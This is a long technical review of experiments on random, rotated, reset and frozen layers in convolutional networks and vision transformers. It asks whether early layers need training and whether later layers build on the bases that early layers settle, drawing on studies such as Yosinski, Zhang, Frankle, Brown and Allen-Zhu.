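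These results are closer to the rainbow view than those from the Myrtle CNN, and filter size may be part of the reason. The benefit of a learned covariance grew with filter size. Trockman and colleagues note that 3×3 filters have very little spatial structure to transfer, and their formula worked poorly at that size. If the Myrtle CNN has 3×3 filters, the spatial part of its covariance may help little, and a rotated layer would gain less over a random one. The covariance across channels could still matter, but the ConvMixer experiments don't test it, because the pointwise layers that mix the channels were trainable throughout. The experiments also changed the filters at every depth at once, so they don't isolate the early layers.

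A layer can also learn the covariance itself. *HalfNet* (2026) describes a layer that keeps its weight vectors random but learns the distribution they are drawn from. Raising the rank of the learned part gives a series of models between fully random and fully trainable. Learning the distribution improved accuracy, which suggests that training can help a layer without setting each weight separately.

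### Covariances that different networks share

If training mainly sets the covariance, separately trained networks should have similar covariances even when their neurons don't match. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, tested this on simplified VGG networks with eight convolutional layers. Beyond the first layer, the main patterns of variation in the spatial filters were nearly the same at every depth, for every filter size tested and for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They then fixed the spatial filters to these patterns, trained only the channel mixing, and aligned the activities of two networks before comparing their channel covariances.

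They scaled their similarity score so that 1 is the agreement expected between two samples from the same covariance, and 0 is the agreement between a covariance and a randomly rotated copy of itself. Unlike the rotation of neurons in the Myrtle CNN, this rotation changes which input directions the layer amplifies.

Networks trained on different sets of natural images had similar weight covariances over several layers, even when the sets had no classes in common, though the similarity decreased with depth. Early layers may therefore learn much the same covariance from any set of natural images. This would help explain why people can reuse early layers for new tasks, but it doesn't show that a network needs this covariance to be accurate.

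Image statistics can't be the only influence on the covariance. Guth and Ménard also trained networks on ImageNet pictures with randomly assigned labels. Two such networks agreed well up to the fifth layer, even if their random labels differed, but their similarity to networks trained on the true labels was only about 0.2. The main spatial patterns, though, were almost the same with random labels as with true ones. Image statistics seem to determine the spatial part of the covariance, while the channel part also depends on whether the labels are related to the image content.

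### Copying one learned property at a time

Spiridonov and colleagues gave random layers one trained property at a time, which shows more of what training changes besides the covariance. In the notation W = UΣV<sup>T</sup>, they combined the trained Σ with random U and V in one version, and the trained U and V with a random Σ in another.

A decoder can recover similar amounts of the input from trained and random layers even if training changed the layers, because the effects of those changes can cancel out. Averaged over the layers of a ResNet-50, the share of the input variance that a decoder could recover was only 0.003 lower with trained weights than with fully random ones. Yet copying the trained U and V raised the share by 0.035, and copying the trained Σ lowered it by 0.021.

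Neither version matches a rotated layer, which has the trained Σ and V but a random U. When copying U and V together raises recoverability, the gain could come from the learned input directions or from how U assigns them to neurons, and a rotation preserves only the first. The input directions seem the more likely source in layers with fewer channels than inputs, because these layers can pass on more information if they respond to the directions in which the input varies most. Separating the two explanations would require randomising U alone and measuring accuracy as well as recoverability.

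Two other versions copied properties that the weight covariance doesn't include. Shifting each neuron's bias so that the neuron fired as often as its trained counterpart lowered recoverability in all 13 networks. This change alone accounted for 87 per cent of the squared difference between trained and random layers in AlexNet, and for 79 per cent in SqueezeNet, a compact image network. Copying the learned scale and shift of batch normalisation also lowered recoverability in nine of the ten networks that use it. Training had adjusted how often individual neurons fire, so it didn't leave everything except the covariance random. These results don't show whether that adjustment helps accuracy, because a layer can become more useful by discarding input that the task doesn't need.

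## Where random early layers fail, and what each test measures

Random first layers reduced accuracy only slightly in several of the CIFAR-10 experiments, but much more in an early test on ImageNet. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) left the first n layers of an eight-layer AlexNet-style network at random weights and trained the layers above. Accuracy fell quickly with one and then two random layers, and was close to chance with three or more.

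### Random first layers on ImageNet

Jarrett and colleagues found random filters nearly as good as trained ones on Caltech-101, a much smaller dataset. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the trained filters in that study overfitted, which made the random ones look good by comparison. Raising the number of ImageNet pictures per class from 1,000 to 1,300 improved the accuracy of their own network only from 54.1 to 55.2 per cent, so it hardly overfitted. They also note that the two studies used different nonlinear functions and layer sizes, and that better choices might make random weights work much better.

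Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet into man-made objects and natural things, trained a network on one half, and copied its first n layers into a network for the other half. The copied layers did better than random ones, even though the two halves shared no classes. Part of what early layers learn is therefore useful for photographs in general. This fits Guth and Ménard's finding that networks trained on different natural images learn similar covariances.

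The large filters in AlexNet's first layer probably explain some of the loss. On a colour image, an 11×11 filter has 363 inputs. If the network had 96 first-layer channels, like the similar networks that Li and colleagues compared, it had about 0.26 channels per input. The later layers of the Myrtle CNN, where random weights also hurt performance, probably have a similar ratio of 0.22. Large random filters also lack the smooth, centred patterns that helped the networks of Trockman and colleagues.

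A first layer with as many outputs as inputs can have random weights without lowering accuracy on ImageNet. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and uses a linear map, the patch projection, to turn each patch into a list of numbers. In *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Chen, Xie and He (2021) froze this projection at random weights in a ViT-B/16, whose 16×16 patches each hold 768 numbers and whose projection also outputs 768. They trained the rest of the network on ImageNet without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to its output. Freezing the projection raised accuracy by 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points at three increasing learning rates, and accuracy with the frozen projection was 73.4 per cent at the largest rate.

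The gain must have come from easier training, because freezing a layer can't let a network compute anything new. Chen and colleagues had noticed that sudden jumps in the gradients appeared in the first layer and reached the last layers tens of steps later. The patch projection is also an easy layer to leave random, because no ReLU or similar function directly follows it. A random 768×768 matrix is invertible with probability one, so it acts more like a change of basis than a set of random features, and the layers above can largely undo it.

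### Lost information or failed training

Near-chance accuracy with three random layers may reflect failed training rather than random layers destroying what the upper layers need. Yosinski and colleagues report that the training loss failed to converge in this case, and that other settings might converge much better. Their training method also failed on a fully trainable network, which stayed at chance when they reduced the training set to between 5 and 100 pictures per class, even though 100 per class gives 100,000 labelled pictures, which is plenty to learn from.

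One cause may be that the random layers shrink the differences in activity between images. If each layer shrinks the spread of its input tenfold, the spread after three layers is a thousandth of what it was, and the trainable layers receive almost the same input for every image. The random layers can't correct their scale as trainable layers could, because their weights are frozen. The network had local response normalisation after layers 1 and 2, but this only reduces activity in channels whose neighbours are strongly active, so it doesn't restore a weak signal. Batch normalisation would have restored it, but *Batch Normalization* (2015) came out a year later.

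Networks with batch normalisation can learn even if all their convolutions are random. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze every convolution in a series of ResNets and trained only the scale and shift that batch normalisation applies to each channel. When they trained the output layer as well, the best network reached 32 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where chance is 0.1 per cent. Training the output layer alone gave 0.8 per cent in a 200-layer network.

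The layers in these networks were not purely random, since training had adjusted the scale and shift of every channel. It switched off between a quarter and a half of the channels by setting their scale close to zero. A trained shift can also move a neuron's crease, but not turn it. ResNets also have residual (skip) connections, which AlexNet lacks. So Frankle and colleagues show that a stack of random convolutions need not prevent training, but it is unclear how much normalisation alone would have helped in 2014.

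Random layers also leave a good deal of information about the classes intact. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) used the outputs of thousands of untrained single-output networks as features for a linear classifier. On ImageNet, 4,096 features from random ResNet-18 networks gave 10.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 3.4 per cent for a linear classifier on about 150,000 pixel values. With 31,568 features, a linear classifier reached 12.2 per cent and a small two-layer network 15.2 per cent. Thousands of separate networks preserve more information than one stack of layers does, so this comparison favours random weights. Still, the results make it unlikely that three random layers removed everything AlexNet needed.

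The near-chance results from layer 3 onwards therefore look largely like a failure of training. The accuracy losses at layers 1 and 2 are harder to explain this way, because those networks did learn. With batch normalisation, the loss in accuracy might be closer to the 3 to 8 points that Gavrikov and Keuper's ImageNet networks with pointwise layers lost when their spatial filters were random.

### Resetting a layer without retraining

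In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) altered trained networks and measured the error without retraining. In one test, re-initialisation, they returned a single layer to the weights it had before training. In another, re-randomisation, they drew new random weights for the layer from the distribution used to initialise it.

The first experiment used a fully connected network, which has no convolutions, with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. It was trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The network was very sensitive to re-initialisation of its first layer but tolerated it in each of the others. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern, with sensitive layers near the input and robust ones near the output. This is the reverse of the rotation result, where the first layers are affected least.

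In ResNets, the sensitive layers are spread through the network. A ResNet is divided into stages, each a series of residual blocks, and the pattern of sensitivity within a stage resembles that of a whole VGG network. The first block of most stages also changes the size of its input, so its skip connection can't pass that input on unchanged.

In the MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between a layer's sensitivity and the distance between its starting and final weights, so the bottom layers' sensitivity doesn't seem to be explained by training changing them most. A layer's position can't be the whole reason either, since the second layer also feeds everything above it and yet tolerated the reset. The main experiments didn't use batch normalisation, but the patterns were still clear when Zhang and colleagues added it.

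Re-randomising layers did far more damage than resetting them to their starting weights. In the MNIST network, new random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to chance, even in layers that had tolerated the reset. The upper layers had learned little that the network needed, but the other layers had adapted to the upper layers' particular random starting weights.

### Why the ranking of the layers reverses

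For example, suppose a network with one neuron per layer and no ReLU computes v·w·x and is trained to output x. Both weights start at 0.5, and training raises both to 1. If we reset w to 0.5, the output is x/2, which is wrong for every input except zero. If we then retrain only v, it settles at 2 and the output is x again. The trained v depended on the change in w, but a different v works with w at its initial value.

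The same holds for larger networks. Let g₀ be the lower part of a network after a reset, and h the trained layers above it. Zhang and colleagues measured the error E(h∘g₀). A retraining test looks for the upper layers h′ with the lowest error E(h′∘g₀). Since h is one of the candidates,

min<sub>h′</sub> E(h′∘g₀) ≤ E(h∘g₀),

if training finds the best candidate and does not overfit. So a layer that tolerates a reset should also be replaceable by its starting weights when the layers above can retrain. A layer that doesn't tolerate a reset may still be replaceable. Training normally puts much of what the network learns into the bottom layers, and the upper layers come to depend on it, but if the bottom layers stay random from the beginning, the upper layers may learn what is missing.

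Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, then reset all the residual blocks except the first in each stage at the same time. The network performed poorly. In a separate run, they froze the same blocks at their starting weights from the beginning and trained everything else. This network's error was 9.17 per cent, against 8.54 per cent for the fully trained network.

The results for deep layers need a different explanation. Top layers tolerate a reset in VGG networks, but in the Myrtle CNN rotating deeper layers does the most damage, even after retraining. A reset restores the starting weights, to which the other layers adapted during training, whereas a rotation creates new creases that the layers below can't adapt to if they are frozen.

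Brown and colleagues' random-feature test replaces every layer up to a given depth, while Zhang and colleagues usually reset one layer at a time. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers, the network tolerated resetting any one layer above the first, but not resetting all of them together. Resetting alternate layers did much less harm than resetting them all, presumably because each reset layer then had trained neighbours.

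Retraining can also fail to find a solution that exists. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied the first n trained layers of a network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the same task from random weights. With one or two frozen layers, the new network did as well as the original. With three to six it did worse, especially with four or five, although the original upper layers would have matched the original performance. When the copied layers could train too, the drop in performance disappeared. Middle layers can therefore look irreplaceable in a retraining test because the new upper layers don't recover the original solution. This could add to the apparent damage from rotating deeper layers if retraining starts from new random weights, but Brown and colleagues don't say that theirs does.

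### Residual blocks that stay at their starting weights

Zhang and colleagues ran the freezing experiment on two datasets and compared it with removing the same blocks. In both cases, they kept and trained the first block of each stage.

| Dataset | Network | Error with all layers trained (%) | Error with most blocks frozen (%) | Error with most blocks removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 8.40 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
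| CIFAR-10 | ResNet101 | 8.53 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet152 | 8.54 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 34.74 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 32.78 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 31.74 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The last column has one value per dataset because all three networks become the same short network when only the first block of each stage is left.

The comparison in that column shows that the random blocks contributed almost nothing on CIFAR-10. Both the frozen ResNet152 and the same network without its frozen blocks did almost as well as the fully trained one, so CIFAR-10 doesn't need many trained blocks. On ImageNet, the random blocks were useful, lowering ResNet152's error by 5.75 points.

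In ResNet50, however, random blocks were worse than no blocks on both datasets. It is unclear why a short series of random blocks does harm when a longer one does not. The paper's table gives no spread for the frozen networks, so it doesn't rule out that training went badly in individual runs. Either way, the experiment doesn't test random early layers, because the first convolution and the first residual block were trained.

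### The tests side by side

The tests differ in what they replace and in how much of the network can adapt afterwards.

| Test | What is replaced | What is retrained | Network and dataset | What the outcome can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random first layers, Yosinski and colleagues | First n layers, by random weights | All layers above | AlexNet design; ImageNet | Whether new upper layers can learn from a random stack with one training method |
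| Random first layers, Brown and colleagues | First l layers, by random weights | All layers above | Myrtle CNN; CIFAR-10 | The same for a small network and an easier dataset |
| Successive rotation, Brown and colleagues | Axes of the first l layers | All layers above | Myrtle CNN; CIFAR-10 | Whether upper layers can do without the learned axes |
| Frozen spatial filters, Gavrikov and Keuper | Spatial filters at every depth | Everything else | ResNets and others; CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Whether trained channel mixing can make up for random filters |
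| Random patch projection, Chen and colleagues | First layer | Everything else | ViT-B/16; ImageNet | Whether the first linear map needs training |
| Re-initialisation, Zhang and colleagues | One layer or block, by its starting weights | Nothing | Fully connected, VGG, ResNet; MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Whether the existing network depends on what the layer learned |
| Re-randomisation, Zhang and colleagues | One layer or block, by new random weights | Nothing | As above | Whether it also depends on the layer's particular starting weights |
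| Frozen blocks, Zhang and colleagues | Most residual blocks | Everything else, from the start | ResNets; CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Whether a network can learn around random blocks |
| Scale and shift only, Frankle and colleagues | All convolutions | Scale and shift of each channel, sometimes the output layer | ResNets; CIFAR-10, ImageNet | How far a network gets by selecting and shifting random features |
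| Linear classifier, Amid and colleagues | Whole network | A classifier on its output | Several designs; CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | How much class information is easy to read after random layers |

Stitching falls between resetting and retraining, because only a small joining layer can adapt. A test of whether early layers can be random must replace those layers completely and let the rest of the network learn. Only the first two tests in the table do this for several layers at once. They differ in network, dataset and training method, so we can't tell from them alone why one had a much worse result.

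### Dataset, width, depth and skip connections

Random layers usually reduce accuracy more on harder datasets. In small ResNets, many residual blocks that tolerated a reset on CIFAR-10 became sensitive on ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper's networks also lost more accuracy on ImageNet. But the networks used for the two datasets often differ too. For example, Zhang and colleagues' ResNets start with 3×3 filters on CIFAR-10, and with 7×7 filters followed by max-pooling on ImageNet. The larger filters could explain part of a larger accuracy drop on ImageNet.

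Their fully connected networks allow a fairer comparison, between MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have ten classes and a similar number of training images. As Zhang and colleagues widened the networks, the layers above the first became more tolerant of resets on both datasets, but less markedly on CIFAR-10, which is harder and needs more of the layers. They suggest that in a wide network the bottom layer can do most of the learning, while the others act as random features.

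Width also helps when most or all of the weights stay random. Frankle and colleagues trained only the scales and shifts of a 14-layer ResNet and reached 48 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Making the network 32 times as wide raised accuracy to 73 per cent. Amid and colleagues trained only the final classifier of their fully connected networks, and extra width improved accuracy slightly.

The two studies found different effects of depth. Frankle and colleagues reached 82 per cent accuracy by deepening their network from 14 to 866 layers, and for the same number of trained scales and shifts, depth raised accuracy more than width did. Amid and colleagues found no benefit from deepening their fully connected networks, and their features got worse in larger ResNets. The results probably differ because Frankle and colleagues trained scales and shifts in every layer, so a deeper network had more random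 features that training could select and adjust. Amid and colleagues trained nothing until the end, so each extra layer probably just scrambled the output of the one before.

Skip connections make random weights less harmful. If a block outputs x + r(x), a random r adds to the signal x but doesn't replace it. The residual blocks that tolerated their starting weights also tolerated a fresh random draw, unlike the layers of the MNIST network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skip connection dominates in these blocks. Amid and colleagues found that random ResNet-18 features became worse without skip connections. So a residual block that works with random weights is weaker evidence for the value of random features than a plain layer that does. But skip connections don't make every block dispensable, since ResNet-18 on ImageNet still has sensitive blocks.

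### Tests since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2014 experiment on a modern convolutional network or vision transformer, making more and more of the early layers random and training the rest on ImageNet. The ConvMixers of Cazenavette and colleagues come closest, but only their first layer was completely random. For vision transformers, the 2021 result covers only the patch projection. It is still unclear whether the first few transformer blocks could also stay random on ImageNet.

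Two studies from 2026 are relevant to this question but don't answer it. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) tested untrained vision transformers on microscope images, measuring how many known biological relationships their features recovered. The score stayed between 0.19 and 0.20 across four network sizes and all depths, so the random transformer blocks neither improved nor harmed the patch projection's features on this task. However, no part of the networks was trained to use the random layers. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) removes layers from trained networks and fits a new linear classifier, which tests whether the remaining layers work without them. Replacing a layer with a random one might work better or worse than removing it.

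On small greyscale images, a random layer can help at the start of a network and do harm near its end. *Half-Layered Neural Networks* (Alpaydin, 2025) tested layers with fixed random weights and a trained scale and shift for each neuron. On FashionMNIST, which has ten classes of clothing images, a linear classifier on the pixels reached 84.6 per cent accuracy, and putting 2,048 of these neurons before it raised accuracy to 85.7 per cent. Two trained convolutional layers with a linear classifier reached 90.3 per cent. Inserting a random layer between the convolutions and the classifier reduced this to between 84 and 86 per cent, depending on the layer's width and the type of random weights. Alpaydin thinks the random neurons smooth the function too much. Accuracy also fell on the training images, so overfitting did not cause the drop.

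## Whether later layers are built on whatever the early layers settle

A network can often do well with a random first layer if the later layers are trained to use it. If trained early layers are also partly arbitrary, later neurons might differ between networks only because the early layers differ. Brown and colleagues tested this by giving two networks the same early layers and checking whether their later neurons matched more closely.

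### Sharing the first blocks

Brown and colleagues note that skip connections make many blocks of a ResNet, ConvNeXt or vision transformer share one set of channels. They suggest that this could pull later layers towards the basis in which the signal first enters those channels. But the early layers that compute this signal tolerate rotation and random replacement. On their argument, skip connections would therefore pull each network's later layers towards the output of nearly random transformations, which differ from run to run.

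The argument requires only that the early basis as a whole differ from run to run, not that the early layers be random. A layer that random weights can replace may still have learned specific filters, and Li and colleagues found some first-layer neurons that recur almost exactly between networks. But the match between first layers is imperfect, which suggests that the basis as a whole does differ.

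The test had four steps:

1. Train a network A.
2. Copy its first l blocks into a new network B and freeze them.
3. Give the rest of B new random weights and train them.
4. Compare the later layers of A and B.

Brown and colleagues made the comparison using permutation correlation and identity stitching, which joins the lower part of one network to the upper part of the other without a trained layer in between. Sharing two blocks was enough to clearly raise the permutation correlation in ConvNeXts trained on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. It also lowered the error of the stitched networks. The paper shows these results only as curves. Brown and colleagues recommend the procedure as a way to fix the basis across training runs that takes little compute, which would help people who study individual neurons or want to combine parts of different networks.

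Some of the rise in correlation may be automatic. The paper reports averaging permutation correlation over all layers in every experiment, and the frozen blocks match perfectly. In a network of 12 blocks with a correlation of 0.4 in each, sharing two blocks would raise the average to 0.5 even if the other ten matched no better than before. Stitching above the shared blocks avoids this problem.

### What skip connections can copy

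Permutation correlation looks for the best pairing of neurons, so their order doesn't matter, but identity stitching works only if channel 17 in A does the same job as channel 17 in B. In a network without skip connections, nothing would line up the channels above the shared blocks, because B's upper layers start from new random weights and any order would work equally well. Skip connections can preserve the order because they add channel 17 of the shared output to channel 17 of the next block's output, and so on through the later blocks. The low error of identity stitching therefore suggests that skip connections help keep the channels aligned.

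They can also produce agreement between networks that have learned nothing in common. Suppose that the shared blocks send a signal x<sub>i</sub> with variance 1 along channel i, and that the later blocks add a<sub>i</sub> in network A and b<sub>i</sub> in network B. If both additions have variance v and are uncorrelated with x<sub>i</sub> and with each other, the correlation between x<sub>i</sub> + a<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> is

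1 / (1 + v).

If the later blocks add as much variance as the shared signal has, the correlation is 0.5 even though a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are unrelated. Finding out whether the later blocks have learned similar neurons would require comparing what each block adds, rather than the running total.

The match could also rise in networks without skip connections. When A and B share two blocks, the third block in each network receives the same numbers in the same order, as a first layer does. First layers match best across networks, probably because similar inputs lead to similar filters, and the third block might match well for the same reason. A good match may not require learning, since Brown and colleagues found that two untrained networks usually match better than two trained ones.

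As a control, they removed the ReLU that a normal ResNet-20 applies after each skip connection, which made the path through the skip connections entirely linear. The results were largely the same, and they conclude that a linear path isn't what makes the bases agree. But both versions still carry channel i to channel i, because a ReLU acts on each channel separately and doesn't change the order. The control therefore doesn't rule out the skip connections themselves as the cause.

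Brown and colleagues also repeated the test on ResNet-20s with four and eight times the usual width. Permutation correlation changed little with width, but width explained some of the success of identity stitching. This fits their earlier finding that wider networks better tolerate noise in their weights. A wide network may work with another network's activity even if their neurons correspond no more closely than those of narrow networks.

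Brown and colleagues do not report sharing the first layers of a network without skip connections, such as the Myrtle CNN. That test would separate the explanations. If sharing raised permutation correlation while identity stitching still failed, shared inputs would be enough to align the neurons, and skip connections would only keep them in order. Brown and colleagues also do not report sharing random blocks instead of trained ones. If later layers simply adopt the basis of their input, their neurons should match about as well with shared random blocks as with shared trained ones.

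### Three claims about early and later layers

Freezing the shared blocks forced the upper layers of B to adapt to them. In ordinary training all layers change together, and the idea that later layers are built on early ones could mean any of three things:

- Early layers stop changing before later layers do.
- Later layers adapt to whatever the early layers provide.
- Early layers need no signal from the layers above them.

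One of these claims can be true without the others. Later layers could keep adapting to early layers that change until the end of training. Early layers could also be shaped by signals from later layers and still stop changing first.

The random-feature experiments are good evidence that later layers can adapt to the early ones. But they provide almost no evidence about which layers stop changing first in ordinary training, because the experimenter decided when the early layers stopped. The rotation experiment and the shared blocks have the same limitation. Random features do provide evidence on whether early layers need a signal from later layers, since a frozen random layer receives none. That evidence covers only the layers that can be left random while accuracy holds, which in many cases is the first one or two.

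Layers can also adapt to the layers above them. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) froze the last layer of a ResNet-20 at its random starting weights, and training on CIFAR-10 went significantly better than usual. The layers below had learned to produce activity that a random classifier could use. So upper layers adapting to frozen lower layers doesn't by itself show that training normally proceeds from the bottom up.

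In some theoretical work, the upper layer continually adjusts to the lower one. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Marion and Berthier for wide two-layer networks with sigmoid activations. They showed that training converges if the output layer updates sufficiently faster than the layer below it. A fast output layer can fit the current hidden layer before that layer moves far, so the hidden layer doesn't have to settle first.

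### Which layers settle first

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared each layer during training with its final state. Layers near the input broadly reached their final form first, although the very top layers were an exception. People used to expect early layers to learn slowest, because the error signal that trains a network starts at the output and can shrink as it passes down through the layers, a problem known as vanishing gradients.

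Their measure, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, first keeps the directions that account for 99 per cent of a layer's variation. It then finds the weighted sums of those directions that correlate most strongly between two versions of the layer, and averages the correlations. Because any weighted sums are allowed, rotating the neurons doesn't change the score. The result therefore shows that an early layer's activity settles into its final subspace before later layers do, but not when the axes within that subspace settle.

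An early layer may also start closer to its final score on this measure. Suppose a first layer has 64 channels and reads patches of 27 numbers. With almost any weights, a linear map can recover the whole patch from the pre-activations, so any two such versions of the layer, trained or not, would have correlations of 1. This no longer holds exactly after the ReLU and the removal of weak directions, but the layer could still score highly before training. Bansal and colleagues also found, using CKA, that trained and untrained early layers arrange images similarly. So a layer can reach its final score early because it has little to learn, even if it doesn't learn any faster.

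Raghu and colleagues used the order they had found to design Freeze Training, which saves computation by freezing the early layers first. A network with ten layers would stop updating the first layer after a tenth of the training time, the second after two tenths, and so on. They froze ResNets one block at a time in the same way. Averaged over ten runs, this appeared to improve accuracy on new images, so the early layers must have been good enough when they were frozen. But they had trained together with the layers above until then, so Freeze Training doesn't show that they could have learned alone.

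Current work on efficient training relies on the same order. In *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) store the output of the frozen layers and discard the layers, so that the rest of the network trains on the stored output. They report that this reduces training computation by up to 24.4 per cent without a considerable loss of accuracy. Earlier attempts lost a lot of accuracy, which they attribute to data augmentation (flipping, cropping or otherwise altering the training images). Flipping a stored channel doesn't always give the same result as flipping the image and recomputing the channel. If they are right, the loss had little to do with the early layers stopping their training too soon.

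*Which Layer is Learning Faster?* also finds that shallower layers tend to converge faster, and attributes this to flatter minima. Near a flat minimum, a small step changes the gradient only slightly, so the gradient remains useful for choosing the next step. The study also reports that shallower layers tend to learn the slowly varying parts of the target function, while deeper layers usually learn the finer parts.

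The cause isn't settled, though. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists other explanations, including that early layers stay close to their starting weights and that their gradients vanish as the loss shrinks. If the gradients vanish, an early layer could stop changing without reaching its best state, so stopping early would be weak evidence that it has finished learning.

Lan and colleagues looked at training on a finer scale, by dividing each change in the loss among the weights. In a small step, the change in loss is approximately

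g₁Δθ₁ + g₂Δθ₂ + …,

where Δθ<sub>i</sub> is the change in weight i and g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. If g<sub>i</sub> is −2 and the weight rises by 0.1, that weight receives credit for lowering the loss by 0.2. Lan and colleagues improved this approximation by also calculating gradients partway through each step, then added up the credit within each layer.

Small bursts of learning often occurred at the same step in all layers. This is evidence against a strict order in which one layer finishes before the next begins. It is consistent with the gradual order that Raghu and colleagues saw, since all layers could learn in the same bursts while the early layers' share of the learning shrinks sooner.

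In the ResNet-20, changes to the first layer's weights during training raised the training loss on balance, consistently over ten runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the layer lagged slightly behind the others as the weights oscillated. Freezing it at its random starting weights prevented this harm, but the neighbouring layers then reduced the loss less, so performance did not change. In the usual ResNet-20 design, this layer has only 16 channels for 27 inputs, so random weights may be able to replace a first layer even with fewer channels than inputs, perhaps because a small patch of a photograph varies mainly in a few directions.

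The experiment also separates two meanings of "settled", which can describe a layer that has stopped changing or one whose further changes the network can do without. The first layer kept changing after training had begun, but the network could do without all of those changes, so the layer was settled only in the second sense.

### Training one layer at a time

If early layers needed no signal from later ones, one could use greedy layer-by-layer training, which trains and freezes the first layer, then trains the second on its output, and so on. In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) tested a version in which each layer trains without any later layers. This version performed much worse than training all the layers together, even though they chose the architecture to favour the greedy method. In VGG and wide ResNet designs of moderate width, its accuracy stopped improving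 after about three layers.

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a lower layer trained alone tries to fit parts of the task that belong to higher layers. They illustrate this with polynomials, and an even simpler function shows the same effect. Let the target be

y = x + 0.1x³,

where x has a standard normal distribution. The lower layer can supply only a multiple of x, and the higher layer adds a multiple of x³. The correct weights are 1 and 0.1. But if the lower layer trains alone, its best weight is 1.3, because x³ is correlated with x and the lower layer tries to account for both terms.

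If the lower layer's weight is frozen at 1.3 and only the higher layer trains, the higher layer's best weight is 0.04 instead of 0.1, because it must also compensate for the lower layer's error. The mean squared error falls from 0.06 to only 0.036. If both layers train, the higher layer fits the cubic term, the lower layer's weight returns to 1, and the error disappears. Allen-Zhu and Li use the term "backward feature correction" for this effect, in which training a higher layer improves the features of a lower one.

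They prove that this happens in deep networks that square their pre-activations instead of applying ReLU. If the first l layers have trained until the remaining error is ε, the mean squared error in the features of a lower layer k is at most of the order of

(α<sub>l+1</sub>² + ε²) / α<sub>k</sub>²,

where α<sub>j</sub> measures how much layer j contributes to the right answer. They assume that each layer contributes much less than the one below it. As training includes more layers, α<sub>l+1</sub> shrinks, and so does the error in layer k.

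The theorem measures this error only after the best rotation of the features, so it doesn't determine which axes a layer should have. The network multiplies the features by a random matrix before squaring them, and training never changes that matrix. This doesn't reduce what the layer can express, because the squares of k(k + 1)/2 random weighted sums of k features are generally enough to build every quadratic function of those features. Correction from later layers can therefore be essential to what a layer represents while its neurons still point in random directions. ReLU networks don't have this exact property, so the theorem is no reason to dismiss the damage that rotation does to them.

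#### How far the correction reaches

Allen-Zhu and Li also measured the effect in a 34-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained the first few convolutional layers, froze some or all of them, and then trained everything above the frozen part. The table gives the final accuracy of single networks in per cent, rearranged by the number of frozen layers. The column headings give the number of extra layers trained with the frozen ones before the freeze.

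| Layers frozen | No extra layers | 2 extra | 4 extra | 6 extra | 8 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| 5 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| 7 | 70.6 | 72.3 | 74.8 | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| 9 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Training all the layers together gave an accuracy of 79.0 to 79.9 per cent across runs. Accuracy fell by about 7 to 10 points when the first three to nine layers had trained alone before being frozen. Most of that drop disappeared when those layers had trained with eight more above them. With 15 to 21 frozen layers and no extra ones, the drop was only about 3 to 5 points, perhaps because most of the frozen layers had trained with many others above them. Later layers could not fully adapt to early layers that had trained alone, so those early layers needed a training signal from the layers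 above.

The first layer is the exception. Freezing it after it had trained alone did not measurably reduce final accuracy, even though the network reached only 16 per cent accuracy at that stage. So backward correction matters in this network, but not noticeably for the first layer, which is the one that best tolerates rotation and random weights in other networks. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test a frozen random first layer for comparison, so it's unclear whether the layer learned something useful alone or didn't need to learn anything.

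Pictures of AlexNet's first layer may suggest otherwise. Allen-Zhu and Li trained this layer alone for 80 epochs, then trained all the layers together for another 120. The filters showed meaningful patterns after the first stage but visibly improved during the second. AlexNet's first-layer filters are much larger than the wide ResNet's, so they may have more to gain. The filters may also look better without making much difference to accuracy, as the wide ResNet result suggests.

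The correction changed the neurons little. In the wide ResNet, Allen-Zhu and Li compared each neuron's weights after the first stage with its weights after all the layers had trained. The average correlation was 0.93 to 0.97, depending on how many layers trained in the first stage. This corresponds to turning each weight vector by roughly 15 to 22 degrees, whereas a random rotation of a wide layer would leave almost no correlation between old and new weights. Training the higher layers therefore refined the neurons that lower layers had already formed rather than replacing them with a new basis. This is the best evidence here that later layers build on axes that the early layers have fixed.

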